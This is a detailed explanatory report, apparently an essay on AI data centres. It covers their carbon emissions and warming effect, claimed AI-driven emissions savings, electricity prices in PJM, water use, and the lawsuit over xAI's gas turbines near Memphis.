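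In Texas, onsite gas plants could cancel most of the emissions savings from a cleaner grid. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* projects that the AI sites planned there would emit about 17 million tonnes in 2030 if they ran on the state's 2024 grid. A cleaner grid would cut this to 10 million, but onsite plants would raise it to 16 million. Across the United States, onsite plants supply 20 per cent of AI sites' electricity in that projection, mostly from simple-cycle turbines, which waste their exhaust heat. If grids were on course for net zero by 2050, US onsite plants would emit about 17 million tonnes more than grid power would have, which is more than the combined emissions of AI sites in all other countries. These figures leave out methane that leaks from wells and pipelines, so they understate the warming effect of gas.

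Companies are still ordering such equipment. Joshi reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in November 2026 to buy 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, which would emit about 6 million tonnes a year. Fossil fuels made up 26 per cent of the potential generation waiting for US grid connections in August 2024 and 51 per cent in August 2026. Many queued plants will never open, but the shift is evidence of what developers want to build.

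Delayed coal closures could have a larger effect per gigawatt. A 1-gigawatt coal plant running at 60 per cent of full output emits about 5.3 million tonnes a year, so keeping it open for five more years adds 26 million tonnes if wind and solar would have replaced it, or about 15 million if gas would have. Vanderbauwhede adds that power companies that keep such plants open for AI will run them, because idle plants earn nothing. That is doubtful, because the plants can run only if somebody buys the power. If AI demand is lower than expected, spare capacity lowers prices, and the plants with the highest fuel costs run less. It is also hard to tell which closures AI delayed. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 has made governments keener on domestic energy, which gives some of them another reason to keep coal plants open.

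### How much warming the emissions cause

Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted over time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimates that each 1,000 billion tonnes raises the world's average temperature by about 0.45°C. A year of data-centre emissions at the level forecast for 2035 therefore adds:

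0.35 billion tonnes × 0.45°C ÷ 1,000 billion tonnes ≈ 0.00016°C

The IPCC's likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C gives 0.00009 to 0.00022°C. The effect accumulates with every further year of emissions.

| Emissions | Billion tonnes | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, 2024 | 0.18 | 0.00008 |
| All data centres, 2035, April 2026 forecast | 0.35 | 0.00016 |
| All data centres, 2035, rapid adoption | 0.5 | 0.00023 |
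| 27 gigawatts of onsite gas over 30 years | 2.4 | 0.0011 |
| 25 years at the 2035 forecast level | 8.75 | 0.0039 |
| All human carbon dioxide emissions, 2026 | 43.3 | 0.019 |

Even 25 years of data centre emissions at the 2035 level would add less than 0.005°C of warming. The Outlook projects at least 2.4°C this century, so data centres would account for very little of it, and AI for even less.

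However, this calculation makes almost any single source look harmless. The whole US power industry emits about 1,485 million tonnes a year, which adds roughly 0.0007°C, yet few people would call that industry irrelevant to the climate. The warming figure shows how much damage a source can do, but whether to cut its emissions also depends on the cost of cutting them.

### The strongest case for alarm

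Vanderbauwhede's growth scenarios lead to much higher emissions than the IEA's forecast. When the model uses the IEA's four scenarios for data-centre electricity, yearly emissions in 2035 are between 350 and 1,250 million tonnes. In the worst case, AI data centres would use up the entire world carbon budget for 2040, which is the amount the world can emit that year and stay on course for a temperature target.

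A rough calculation shows what the worst case requires. Suppose that the budget for 2040 is 10 billion tonnes, a little under a quarter of present emissions, and that half of AI's emissions come from electricity and half from manufacturing, the split Vanderbauwhede finds in the worst case. At 300 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity half would take about 16,700 TWh:

5 billion tonnes ÷ 300 grams per kilowatt-hour ≈ 16,700 TWh

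That is about 60 per cent of all the electricity the world used in 2025, and fourteen times what the IEA expected data centres to use in 2035. The result depends mainly on demand following the industry's most ambitious plans for fifteen years, despite the shortages of chips, turbines and money that are already slowing construction.

The comparison also sets AI's emissions in a world that misses its climate target against a budget from a world that meets it. The budget can be as small as 10 billion tonnes in 2040 only if the world is cutting emissions steeply, and its power plants would then be far cleaner than current trends imply. Vanderbauwhede uses the world-average grid, which is improving much more slowly. The assumed three-year server life also adds to the total. The scenarios are best read as a warning that the industry's growth plans conflict with climate targets.

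Other alarming projections also assume many years of fast growth. According to a University of Cambridge report from the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, the technology sector's energy use could be 5 to 25 times higher by 2040. A fivefold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 11 per cent a year, which is plausible given recent rates. A 25-fold rise requires sustained growth of 24 per cent a year, well above data centres' growth in 2025, a year of record investment.

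The largest warming figure comes from *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, which adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. With weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C by 2100 if it affects growth about as much as earlier computing did, and 0.8°C if it starts a new industrial revolution. By the IPCC's ratio of warming to CO2 emissions, 0.1°C corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes, more than 600 years of data-centre emissions at the 2035 level. Two assumptions explain most of the gap between the paper's estimate and that level of emissions. In the milder case, AI enlarges the economy, which accounts for more than half of its gross addition to emissions in 2100. Computing itself emits 9.9 billion tonnes a year by then, 28 times the IEA's figure for 2035, because AI investment in the model grows for the rest of the century while carbon prices stay very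 low. Even without AI, world emissions in the model reach 61.8 billion tonnes in 2100, over 40 per cent more than today, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that emissions have almost stopped growing.

### Ireland and the United Kingdom

Data centres can seriously threaten one country's climate targets even when they hardly affect the world's. A grid that has to supply a lot of new demand needs more wind farms just to keep its fossil generation from rising. Gabbatiss reports that data centres used around 21 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2025, and that one analysis put their share in Dublin at 79 per cent. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence spells a real climate disaster*, Jennie Stephens, a professor of climate justice at Maynooth, puts the national share at 22 per cent and gives a projection of 30 per cent by 2030. The IEA had estimated that the national share could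 reach 32 per cent by 2026, but that now looks too high, mainly because a shortage of grid capacity halted new construction around Dublin.

Stephens also claims that the growth of data centres around the world has "eliminated the possibility" of meeting the Paris climate agreement. The Irish figures do not support this. Data centres use such a high share of Ireland's electricity because several of the world's largest technology companies have their European base in this small country. Worldwide, data centres cause about half a per cent of emissions from burning fuel, and the agreement would be nearly as hard to meet if they all closed.

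British estimates differ more widely. The government's latest figures put emissions from the planned AI build-out at 34 to 123 million tonnes between 2025 and 2035, or 0.9 to 3.4 per cent of the country's total, according to the Irish Examiner's *Climate impact of AI vastly underestimated amid warning over data centres*. In CETEx's *UK Data Centres* (2026), London School of Economics researchers calculate that data centres could add about 12 million tonnes a year by 2035, comparable to the country's shipping or waste sector. *AI climate trajectories* projects that British AI sites will emit only 0.7 million tonnes in 2030, at 86 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that intensity, emitting 12 million tonnes would require 140 TWh of electricity, over 40 per cent of current British demand. The 12-million-tonne estimate is therefore plausible only if many sites burn gas or run on a much dirtier grid.

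Carbon Brief reported that companies have committed money to 71 new British data centres which, if built, would need about 20 gigawatts, compared with average national demand of 37 gigawatts. The British government left AI growth out of the emissions projections in its plan for 2035. A country that has already allocated its permitted emissions to homes, cars and factories must offset emissions from new data centres with extra cuts elsewhere, so even an additional 1 per cent can cause a political fight.

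### Whether a small share is an excuse

In The Irish Times' *The AI revolution is an opportunity for Ireland*, former Irish environment minister Eamon Ryan rejects the argument that a sector's or country's emissions are too small to matter. He writes that "we'll just burn up with all the exemption clauses" if every sector or country says this.

Ryan is right that a small share of emissions does not justify an exemption. A hundred sectors that each cause 1 per cent of emissions together cause all of them, and a sector's share depends partly on how finely the economy is divided. The world steel industry has a large share, for example, though each mill has a small one. But the argument applies equally to every source, so it cannot show that AI deserves more attention than aviation or cement. It supports treating a tonne from a data centre like a tonne from anywhere else, with the same carbon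 price or the same duty to cut.

Data centres might still deserve more effort than their share of emissions suggests if those emissions are unusually cheap to avoid. Ryan says clean energy parks with wind power, batteries and backup generators running on vegetable oil could eliminate 95 per cent of a data centre's emissions at relatively low cost. If the same cut were possible worldwide, data centre emissions would fall from 350 million tonnes to about 18 million. The article gives no costs, and a site in Texas that needs power next year may not be able to wait for a wind farm. Even so, AI companies have more money than most industries and are choosing their power supply now, and a requirement for clean power is much easier to meet before a gas plant is built than after.

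### What a peak in world emissions would change

Evans reports that, according to the IEA's Outlook, world carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2025. The Outlook also projects that data-centre electricity use will double by 2030, so in the IEA's view the AI boom need not prevent a peak.

The evidence for a lasting fall in global emissions is still thin. The Global Carbon Project projects that fossil emissions will fall 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, with a range from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise. Much of the fall comes from oil, after the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, while coal emissions are still rising slightly. According to Carbon Brief, total emissions, including those from land use, will probably reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes because of peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia.

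If emissions have peaked, data centres will slow the decline slightly. A fall of 0.4 per cent is about 150 million tonnes a year. Without the 25 million tonnes that data centres add, the fall would be about 175 million, or 0.46 per cent. Both rates are far below what climate targets require. The world can emit only about 150 billion more tonnes to keep warming to 1.5°C. At the present rate it will emit that much in less than four years, and removing every data centre would extend that time by about a week.

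## Counting emissions that AI avoids or adds elsewhere

Technology companies often argue that AI will cut more carbon than it emits by helping factories, grids, buildings and vehicles waste less energy. The potential savings are large enough for that, but the best-known estimates assume widespread adoption and leave out most of the ways AI could raise emissions, such as helping companies extract more oil or speeding up economic growth.

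A saving has to meet four conditions before it can offset AI's own emissions. The AI has to work in ordinary use as well as in a trial, and enough companies and households have to adopt it. The saving must not be one that would have happened anyway, for example because a company would have installed a cheaper control system without AI. Finally, the saving must not be lost to rebound, in which lower costs lead to more consumption. A haulage firm that saves 8 per cent on fuel, for instance, can lower its prices and carry more freight.

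### The IEA's estimates

In 2025 the IEA modelled a Widespread Adoption Case, in which existing AI tools spread through industry, transport and buildings. The agency estimated that these tools would avoid 1,400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, four times what data centres emit that year in its central forecast. Axios reported the saving as about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions. It comes from many modest improvements, such as better control of heating and cooling, which can cut a building's energy use by around 10 per cent, and better routes and driving, which can cut a vehicle's by 5 to 10 per cent.

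The case is a possibility, not a forecast. The IEA saw no momentum towards adoption on this scale and warned that the total effect in 2035 could be marginal. Its analysts wrote in RiEnergia that hopes of AI alone solving the emissions problem also appear overstated.

In April 2026 the IEA put the potential energy savings from AI at over 13 exajoules by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final energy use (the energy that reaches consumers). Indonesia uses about that much in a year. The estimate relies on the same 2025 analysis as the older figure, so it does not independently confirm that figure.

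### Why energy companies are slow to adopt AI

When the IEA asked energy companies to name the greatest barrier to using AI and digital technology in their daily work, the most common answer was a lack of digital skills among their staff. Other answers included limited knowledge of what AI could do, concerns about data protection, high costs and uncertain returns. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of AI professionals in utilities, oil, gas and mining was on average 40 per cent lower than in industries such as finance and education.

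The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) includes an earlier survey of grid operators in 13 countries. Nearly 70 per cent used AI to plan maintenance and operations, and 54 per cent to plan new grid capacity. Only 23 per cent used it to run the grid in real time, where the agency thinks it could help most. Their caution is understandable, since a mistake in real-time operation could cause a blackout.

Training can fix a shortage of skills, but some utilities also have a financial reason to avoid AI. Many regulators let a utility earn a set return on the money it invests in equipment. As the IEA's April 2026 report points out, the utility can then profit more from building a power line than from buying software that makes the line unnecessary. Data is also scarce. Only 43 per cent of the world's electricity meters are smart meters, and policies that open up electricity data cover a tenth of consumption.

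### How a claimed saving shrinks

The IEA's figure of 1,400 million tonnes can illustrate how much these conditions matter. Suppose that adoption reaches only 40 per cent of the level in the IEA's case, that a quarter of the resulting saving would have happened without AI, and that rebound uses up a fifth of the rest. These percentages are invented, but none is extreme.

| Step | Calculation | Million tonnes avoided in 2035 |
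|---|---|---|
| Widespread adoption | | 1,400 |
| Lower adoption | 1,400 × 0.40 | 560 |
| Without savings that would have happened anyway | 560 × 0.75 | 420 |
| After rebound | 420 × 0.80 | 336 |

The result is slightly less than the 350 million tonnes that data centres would emit, so the fourfold advantage disappears. Adoption is the most uncertain of the three assumptions. The saving would be 504 million tonnes at 60 per cent adoption and 168 million at 20 per cent. Rebound could also be much larger in some uses. The IEA warns that driverless cars could draw passengers away from public transport, which might cancel the fuel savings from better driving.

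### Stern's larger estimate

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) give a higher estimate in *Green and intelligent*, a paper by researchers at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq. They estimate that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in power, food and cars alone. Their total includes other greenhouse gases, converted into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

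Stern and colleagues started from the S-shaped curve that new technologies tend to follow, with slow early sales, rapid growth and then saturation. They rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each low-carbon product was, judged how far AI would improve those ratings by 2035, and used the curve to calculate how much adoption would rise as a result. For power and cars, they also estimated gains in efficiency.

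| Sector | What AI does in the estimate | Billion tonnes avoided in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Helps grids get up to 20 per cent more output from wind and solar | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Makes substitutes tastier and, in the higher case, cheaper | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars | Increases vehicle sharing and makes electric cars cheaper and easier to charge | 0.5 to 0.6 |

The power estimate looks optimistic. The extra output has to come mainly from switching turbines and panels off less often and keeping them in better repair, because better forecasts don't increase the wind. A 20 per cent gain is possible only if turbines and panels now lose about a sixth of what they could produce, which is more than is lost on most grids.

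The food estimate depends on a rapid change in diets. Without AI, substitutes reach 8 to 14 per cent of the market by 2035, but in the most ambitious case they reach 27 to 50 per cent. Most of the saving from cars comes from sharing, which avoids 0.4 billion tonnes. Cars and other light vehicles emitted 3.2 billion tonnes in 2023, so a 12.5 per cent increase in driving from that level would cancel the saving from sharing.

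Stern and colleagues expect data centres to emit 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes in 2035, so even their lowest estimate of the savings is twice their highest estimate of the emissions. But they left out rebound and any use of AI in high-emission activities. Their data are available only on request, which makes the judgements behind the ratings hard to check.

Al Gore, the former US vice-president, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that Stern had predicted a 6 to 9 per cent reduction in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030, as Borenstein and McDermott reported. Gore's percentage is roughly right, but the estimate is for 2035, not 2030. The three sectors emitted 27.2 billion tonnes in 2023, about half the world's total, so the estimated saving is 6 to 10 per cent of current global emissions.

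The 2030 date may come from a study by Google and the consultancy BCG, which gave a range of 5 to 10 per cent by that year. Stern and colleagues cite that study but note that it was not peer-reviewed and came from companies that sell AI services. Gore also presented a potential saving as a prediction. LSE's announcement of the Stern paper, *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*, makes the result conditional on people applying AI effectively.

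### Older machine learning and generative AI

Most documented savings come from older kinds of machine learning, often called traditional AI, which find patterns, make predictions or automate a specific task. Generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators, produces new text, pictures or video. A steelworks in Brazil, for example, uses less fuel per tonne of iron by forecasting its blast furnace temperatures with AI, a task that doesn't require generative AI.

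Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report for a group of environmental organisations, examined 154 claims about AI's climate benefits. Only 26 per cent of them cited published academic papers and 36 per cent cited no evidence, according to *36% of claims that AI benefits the climate did not cite any*, a summary by CAAD, one of those organisations. Joshi found no case of a consumer product such as ChatGPT or Gemini leading to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. Anyone who offers the savings as a reason to build more data centres should be able to document them, though a claim without a citation may still be true. Companies defended their methods, according to National Herald's *Report questions Big Tech claims that AI can help fight climate change*.

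The IEA also distinguishes specialised models for science and energy, which typically use far less energy, from the largest generative models, which are the main cause of growth in data-centre electricity use. Subtracting the steelworks' savings from a chatbot's emissions therefore credits the chatbot with savings made by a different technology. Society could keep most of the documented savings while building far fewer AI data centres.

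The two kinds of AI overlap, however. Designs developed for generative AI have improved predictions of how new materials behave, and researchers increasingly use language models. At one US laboratory, AI predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than standard calculations, and one candidate could cut the lithium a battery needs by about 70 per cent. Discoveries like this could eventually avoid more emissions than better thermostats, but the IEA's figures of 1,400 million tonnes and 13 exajoules don't include them.

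### Oil, gas and older power plants

Oil and gas companies already use AI to find deposits and run their wells. AI can reduce emissions by helping them detect methane leaks, but it can also make extraction cheaper. e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels* reports that lower costs could raise demand for oil and gas, and therefore emissions.

Using AI to extract more oil could add emissions comparable to those of data centres. If AI allowed companies to extract an extra million barrels a day, about 1 per cent of world supply, burning that oil would emit roughly 157 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If half of it replaced oil from other fields, the increase would be about 78 million tonnes, more than a third of what data centres emitted in 2025. The true figure is hard to measure because companies rarely know whether they would have drilled a new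 well without AI.

AI could also raise or lower emissions from power plants. The IEA estimated in 2025 that AI could make coal and gas plants more efficient through better operation and maintenance, avoiding 850 million tonnes of emissions a year. But the same tools could extend the life of all power plants by four years, which would postpone the retirement of 170 gigawatts of coal capacity by 2035. Running at 60 per cent of full output, those coal plants would emit about 900 million tonnes a year, which would cancel the entire reduction if wind and solar would otherwise have replaced them. Longer-lived wind and solar farms would offset some of these emissions. The agency adds that keeping old plants open could avoid building new ones that would run for decades.

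### The effect of faster growth

If AI makes workers more productive, the economy will grow faster and people will buy more goods, travel and heating. The IEA's 2026 summary says this could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent, but the detailed chapter gives a narrower range of 0.9 to 2.6 per cent, or 6 to 19 exajoules. The summary's range may be a rounded version of the chapter's figure for economic growth, 1.3 to 3.8 per cent, which is based on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Energy demand rises less than output because AI mainly boosts office-based services in richer countries, and these services need relatively little energy.

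If emissions rose in proportion to energy demand, growth would add roughly 0.3 to 0.9 billion tonnes a year at today's emission levels. That is about 1 to 2.5 times data centres' own emissions in 2035. The 13.5 exajoules that AI could save is within the range that growth could add, so it is unclear from these estimates whether AI would raise or lower energy use.

The IEA warns against simply adding and subtracting these figures, because they are not equally reliable. Its forecast for data centres is the most reliable, whereas the savings are extrapolated from individual case studies and the estimated growth effect depends on economic models whose results vary widely. The agency finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than AI-driven growth would.

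Over a longer period, economic growth could matter more. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) describes a climate simulation by John Sterman, a management professor, and Jennifer Turliuk, who runs the company Koru Labs. In the simulation, warming in 2100 rises from 3.3 to 3.6°C if AI eventually makes the world economy 25 per cent larger. The scenario assumes far more growth than the IEA does for 2035, and no strong new climate policy. Sterman and Turliuk recommend a carbon price, which would allow the economy to grow with lower emissions.

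### Whether future savings can excuse present pollution

Simon Stiell, the United Nations climate chief, said at the COP31 climate talks in Turkey in November 2026 that "claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now." He was speaking at the launch of a voluntary pledge to run data centres on clean power. The emissions are already happening, while the savings may never arrive. Sterman adds that even if later innovations offset the warming, they will not bring back the forests and crops lost in the meantime.

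The best reply is that long-term warming depends on total emissions, so avoiding a tonne in 2035 largely makes up for emitting one today. If data centres emit an average of 280 million tonnes a year over the next decade, they will emit 2.8 billion tonnes in total. If AI then saved the IEA's full 1,400 million tonnes a year while data centres emitted 350 million, the net saving would offset that total in less than three years. With the reduced saving of 336 million tonnes, data centres would still emit more each year than AI saved, and the total would keep rising.

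Even if the savings are real and justify the AI tools that produce them, they don't justify powering data centres with gas, because a grid operator's forecasting model saves just as much carbon when it runs on wind or nuclear power. Gore, who is less worried about AI's emissions than many others, still calls carbon-free power for data centres essential. Roberta Pierfederici, one of Stern's co-authors, told Schonhardt (2025) that concern about data-centre emissions is valid and that governments need to guide how people use AI for it to fulfil its potential to help the climate.

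## Electricity bills, water and air near data centres

Carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever a power plant emits it, but smog, water shortages and higher bills are local, so a data centre that hardly changes world emissions can still harm its neighbours. One example is the gas plant that xAI built in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a data centre across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee. Its first 27 turbines can generate at least 495 megawatts. If they ran at full power all year and emitted 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, they would emit about 2.2 million tonnes, less than 0.01 per cent of the world's fossil emissions. Yet they probably make the site the largest industrial source of smog-causing nitrogen oxides in greater Memphis, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

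### How new demand changes electricity prices

Much of an electricity bill pays for power lines and plants that cost the same however much power people use. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, or 10 cents of fixed costs per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 2 TWh and the utility has capacity to spare, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $300 million a year on lines and plants, the fixed cost rises to 10.8 cents. In this example, the data centre lowers other customers' bills as long as it adds less than $200 million a year to fixed costs.

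The IEA compares the favourable case, in which data centres lower electricity prices, to an airline that can cut fares on a route because its planes are reliably full. Data centres fit the comparison in that they use power day and night. But they open faster than utilities can build the infrastructure to supply them, and nobody knows in advance how much power they will use. If a utility builds for a data centre that never reaches its expected demand, it has to recover the cost from its other customers.

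### What has happened to bills

The best evidence suggests that data centres slightly lowered US electricity prices in the years up to 2024. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that between 2015 and 2024 each 10 per cent increase in data-centre capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4 per cent. At that rate, doubling capacity would lower them by about 3 per cent. Simply comparing states would be misleading, because companies may choose places where power is already cheap. The study therefore uses instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in data-centre growth unrelated to local prices. Supply shortages could reverse the effect, according to the study.

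Data centres have probably already raised electricity bills in the PJM market, which covers 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM runs the grid there and holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn for electricity. Every plant that PJM accepts receives the same price, so a little extra demand can raise the cost of all the capacity. If 130 gigawatts cost $200 per megawatt per day, the yearly bill is $9.5 billion. If demand rises to 138 gigawatts and the price to $325, the bill is $16.4 billion, which is 72 per cent more for 6 per cent more capacity.

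Those invented figures are close to what happened in July 2026, when PJM bought about 138 gigawatts for $16.4 billion. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributed $6.3 billion of that to data centres, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Over four auctions, the monitor attributed $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 per cent, to data centres. It compared the actual results with an estimate of what the auctions would have cost without them.

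Data centres that did not yet exist accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in extra cost that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive. PJM has to buy capacity ahead of time, so its customers pay for forecast demand even if some of the sites never open.

Spreading the $6.3 billion over the roughly 800 TWh that PJM delivers in a year gives a rough estimate of about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $80 a year for a home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. The amount will vary by state and utility, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *Data Center Power Demand Expected to Add Billions in Costs Across Maryland* (2026), and capacity is only one part of the bill. The charge applies from June 2028, so it is not in the bills people have already paid. PJM's total wholesale cost did rise 54 per cent in 2025, to $67 billion, according to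 Utility Dive, but that figure includes fuel as well as capacity.

New power plants are not being added fast enough to bring capacity prices down, although high prices are supposed to attract enough of them to do so eventually. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 in 2030, while obstacles outside the market are slowing new supply, according to Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. Until new plants can connect, much of the extra money from higher prices goes to the owners of existing ones.

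The national study and the PJM figures are consistent because the study ends in 2024, and the first of PJM's expensive auctions didn't affect customers until June 2025.

### Tariffs that make data centres pay

Some regulators have created special tariffs for data centres to protect other customers from the cost of unused lines and plants. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved one for the utility AEP Ohio. New data centres above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they request, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years. The tariff also discourages speculative requests, and requests in AEP Ohio's queue fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 after it took effect. Virginia's regulator approved similar terms for the utility Dominion in November 2025, with 14-year contracts and minimum payments of 85 per cent for the grid and 60 per cent for generation.

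These tariffs work well for costs that a utility can trace to one customer, such as a new substation. They do much less about wholesale prices, which rise for everyone when supply is short. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026), a study partly from a US government laboratory, finds that these price rises affect households more than the cost of strengthening the grid does. To protect households, regulators therefore also have to require data centres to bring new supply or to cut their use when power is scarce. The IEA suggests offering faster connections to sites that agree to such cuts.

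### Water on site and at power plants

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water. The power plants that supply them also use water, in cooling towers and through evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Berkeley Lab's December 2024 report estimated that US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres on site in 2023 and about 800 billion litres through the electricity they used. A company that reports only on-site use can therefore leave out most of its water footprint.

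Water figures also differ because some count withdrawal and others count consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a river, aquifer or public supply, while consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because it evaporates. An older power plant may withdraw a huge volume of river water and return about 97 per cent of it, somewhat warmer. A cooling tower withdraws much less but evaporates most of it.

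Data centres account for a small share of US water use. US irrigation consumed about 280 billion litres a day in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey. At that rate, irrigation consumes as much water in six hours as data centres consumed on site in all of 2023. Including the water used to generate their electricity raises the figure to about three days.

Data centres can strain a town's limited water supply even when their share of national water use is small. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, according to *The Oregonian*. Evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather, when gardens and farms do too. Companies can cool with air or sealed loops of liquid instead, but this usually takes more electricity, which moves some of the water use to power plants. The switch is worthwhile in a dry basin if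 those plants are somewhere wetter.

A widely repeated claim is that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water for every question. It misquotes a study by Li, Yang and colleagues, *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, which estimated that the older model GPT-3 consumed a half-litre bottle for every 10 to 50 medium-length answers:

500 millilitres ÷ 10 to 50 answers = 10 to 50 millilitres per answer

Newer figures are much lower. Elsworth and colleagues reported that Google's median Gemini prompt consumed 0.26 millilitres of water for cooling in May 2025. Generating the 0.24 watt-hours of electricity it used would consume about another 1.1 millilitres, at the US average of roughly 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour. The total would be 1.3 or 1.4 millilitres per prompt, so a half-litre bottle would cover more than 350 prompts.

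Ritchie's heavy user of AI agents, who needs 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, would consume about 12 litres of water a day at US average rates, most of it through power generation. Masley suspects that the water objection is popular because water is precious and physical, while AI output appears briefly on a screen and is forgotten. That may explain why the bottle claim spread, but it doesn't answer the concerns of a town that is short of water.

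### The gas turbines near Memphis

xAI has two large data centres in Memphis. At the first, Colossus 1, residents of Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood, objected to turbines that the company was running without permits. The county health department permitted 15 of them in July 2025. That same month, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines it planned in Southaven, for Colossus 2, would need no permit. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

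The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026. Its complaint says the company installed turbines between August and December 2025 without the permits the Clean Air Act requires (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Earthjustice, the environmental law group representing the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* that the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Each year, the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

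These are the plaintiffs' figures for what the turbines could emit, so actual emissions may be lower, but the figures are still large for a single site. Backup generators at data centres across Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the world, are permitted to emit about 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year but typically emit around 7 per cent of that, or roughly 900 tons.

Regulators have disagreed about the plant. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled in January 2026 that such turbines need permits before they run, and Earthjustice cites drone footage of turbines operating in Southaven nearly two weeks later. Mississippi then issued a permit for 41 turbines, which the NAACP (2026) and local groups appealed on 9 April. In May, the plaintiffs asked the court to shut down the unpermitted turbines. By mid-May, there were 57 turbines on site, according to court filings.

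The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June, with support from Mississippi's governor, according to Mississippi Today's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). On 19 October the court refused the department's request to end the case. Four days later, citing national security and the military's use of Grok, the department asked for a declaration that the suit could not continue over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

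On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's case and ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources". She accepted that the state had told xAI otherwise, but held that the state's view did not bind the court. The court has not yet decided whether xAI must pay penalties or install pollution controls.

The penalties could be too small to deter a company that wants to open a data centre quickly. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, so one violation lasting 300 days would cost about $37 million. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the total would be about $1 billion. A 495-megawatt AI data centre costs $20 billion to $25 billion to build, based on IEA figures, and a year's delay could cost its owner more than either penalty.

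### Putting a money value on the health damage

Most data centres take power from the grid, so most of their air pollution comes from distant power plants. Han, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Health-Informed Computing*, estimated the resulting harm to health across the United States. They calculated data centres' share of electricity use in each grid region and assigned them the same share of the region's power-plant pollution. They added emissions from backup generators, which they assumed to be 10 per cent of permitted levels. They used COBRA, an EPA model, to estimate where the wind carries the pollution, how many people become ill or die, and the monetary value of that harm.

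| Year and scenario | Electricity (TWh) | Deaths | Health cost ($ billion) | Cost per household ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 176 | 433 (320 to 546) | 6.7 (5.0 to 8.3) | 47 |
| 2028, low growth | 325 | 705 (529 to 880) | 11.7 (8.9 to 14.4) | 79 |
| 2028, high growth | 580 | 1,262 (947 to 1,576) | 20.9 (16.0 to 25.9) | 142 |

For 2023, the health cost works out at 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 44 per cent of what data centres paid for the electricity. It was only 1.3 per cent of the health cost of all fuel burned in US power stations, factories and buildings. Under Smith and colleagues' newer forecast of 464 TWh for 2028, the cost would be near $17 billion. These figures cover data centres of every kind.

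The ranges are too narrow, because they mainly reflect uncertainty about how deadly the pollution is. COBRA's underlying emissions data are based on the regulations in force in May 2018, and power plants have changed since then. Han and colleagues call the results a first approximation. They left out chip factories. They also treated onsite gas plants as too rare to model separately, so the estimate would miss much of the damage from a site like Southaven.

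The pollution often harms people far from the data centres. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia. In the hardest-hit county, the cost per household is about seven times the national average, or roughly $330 a year. Even Virginia's backup generators cause more damage per household in Montgomery County, Maryland, across the Potomac River, than in Loudoun County, which has the most data centres (an average of $47 compared with $30).

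### Who bears the harm, and which rules could prevent it

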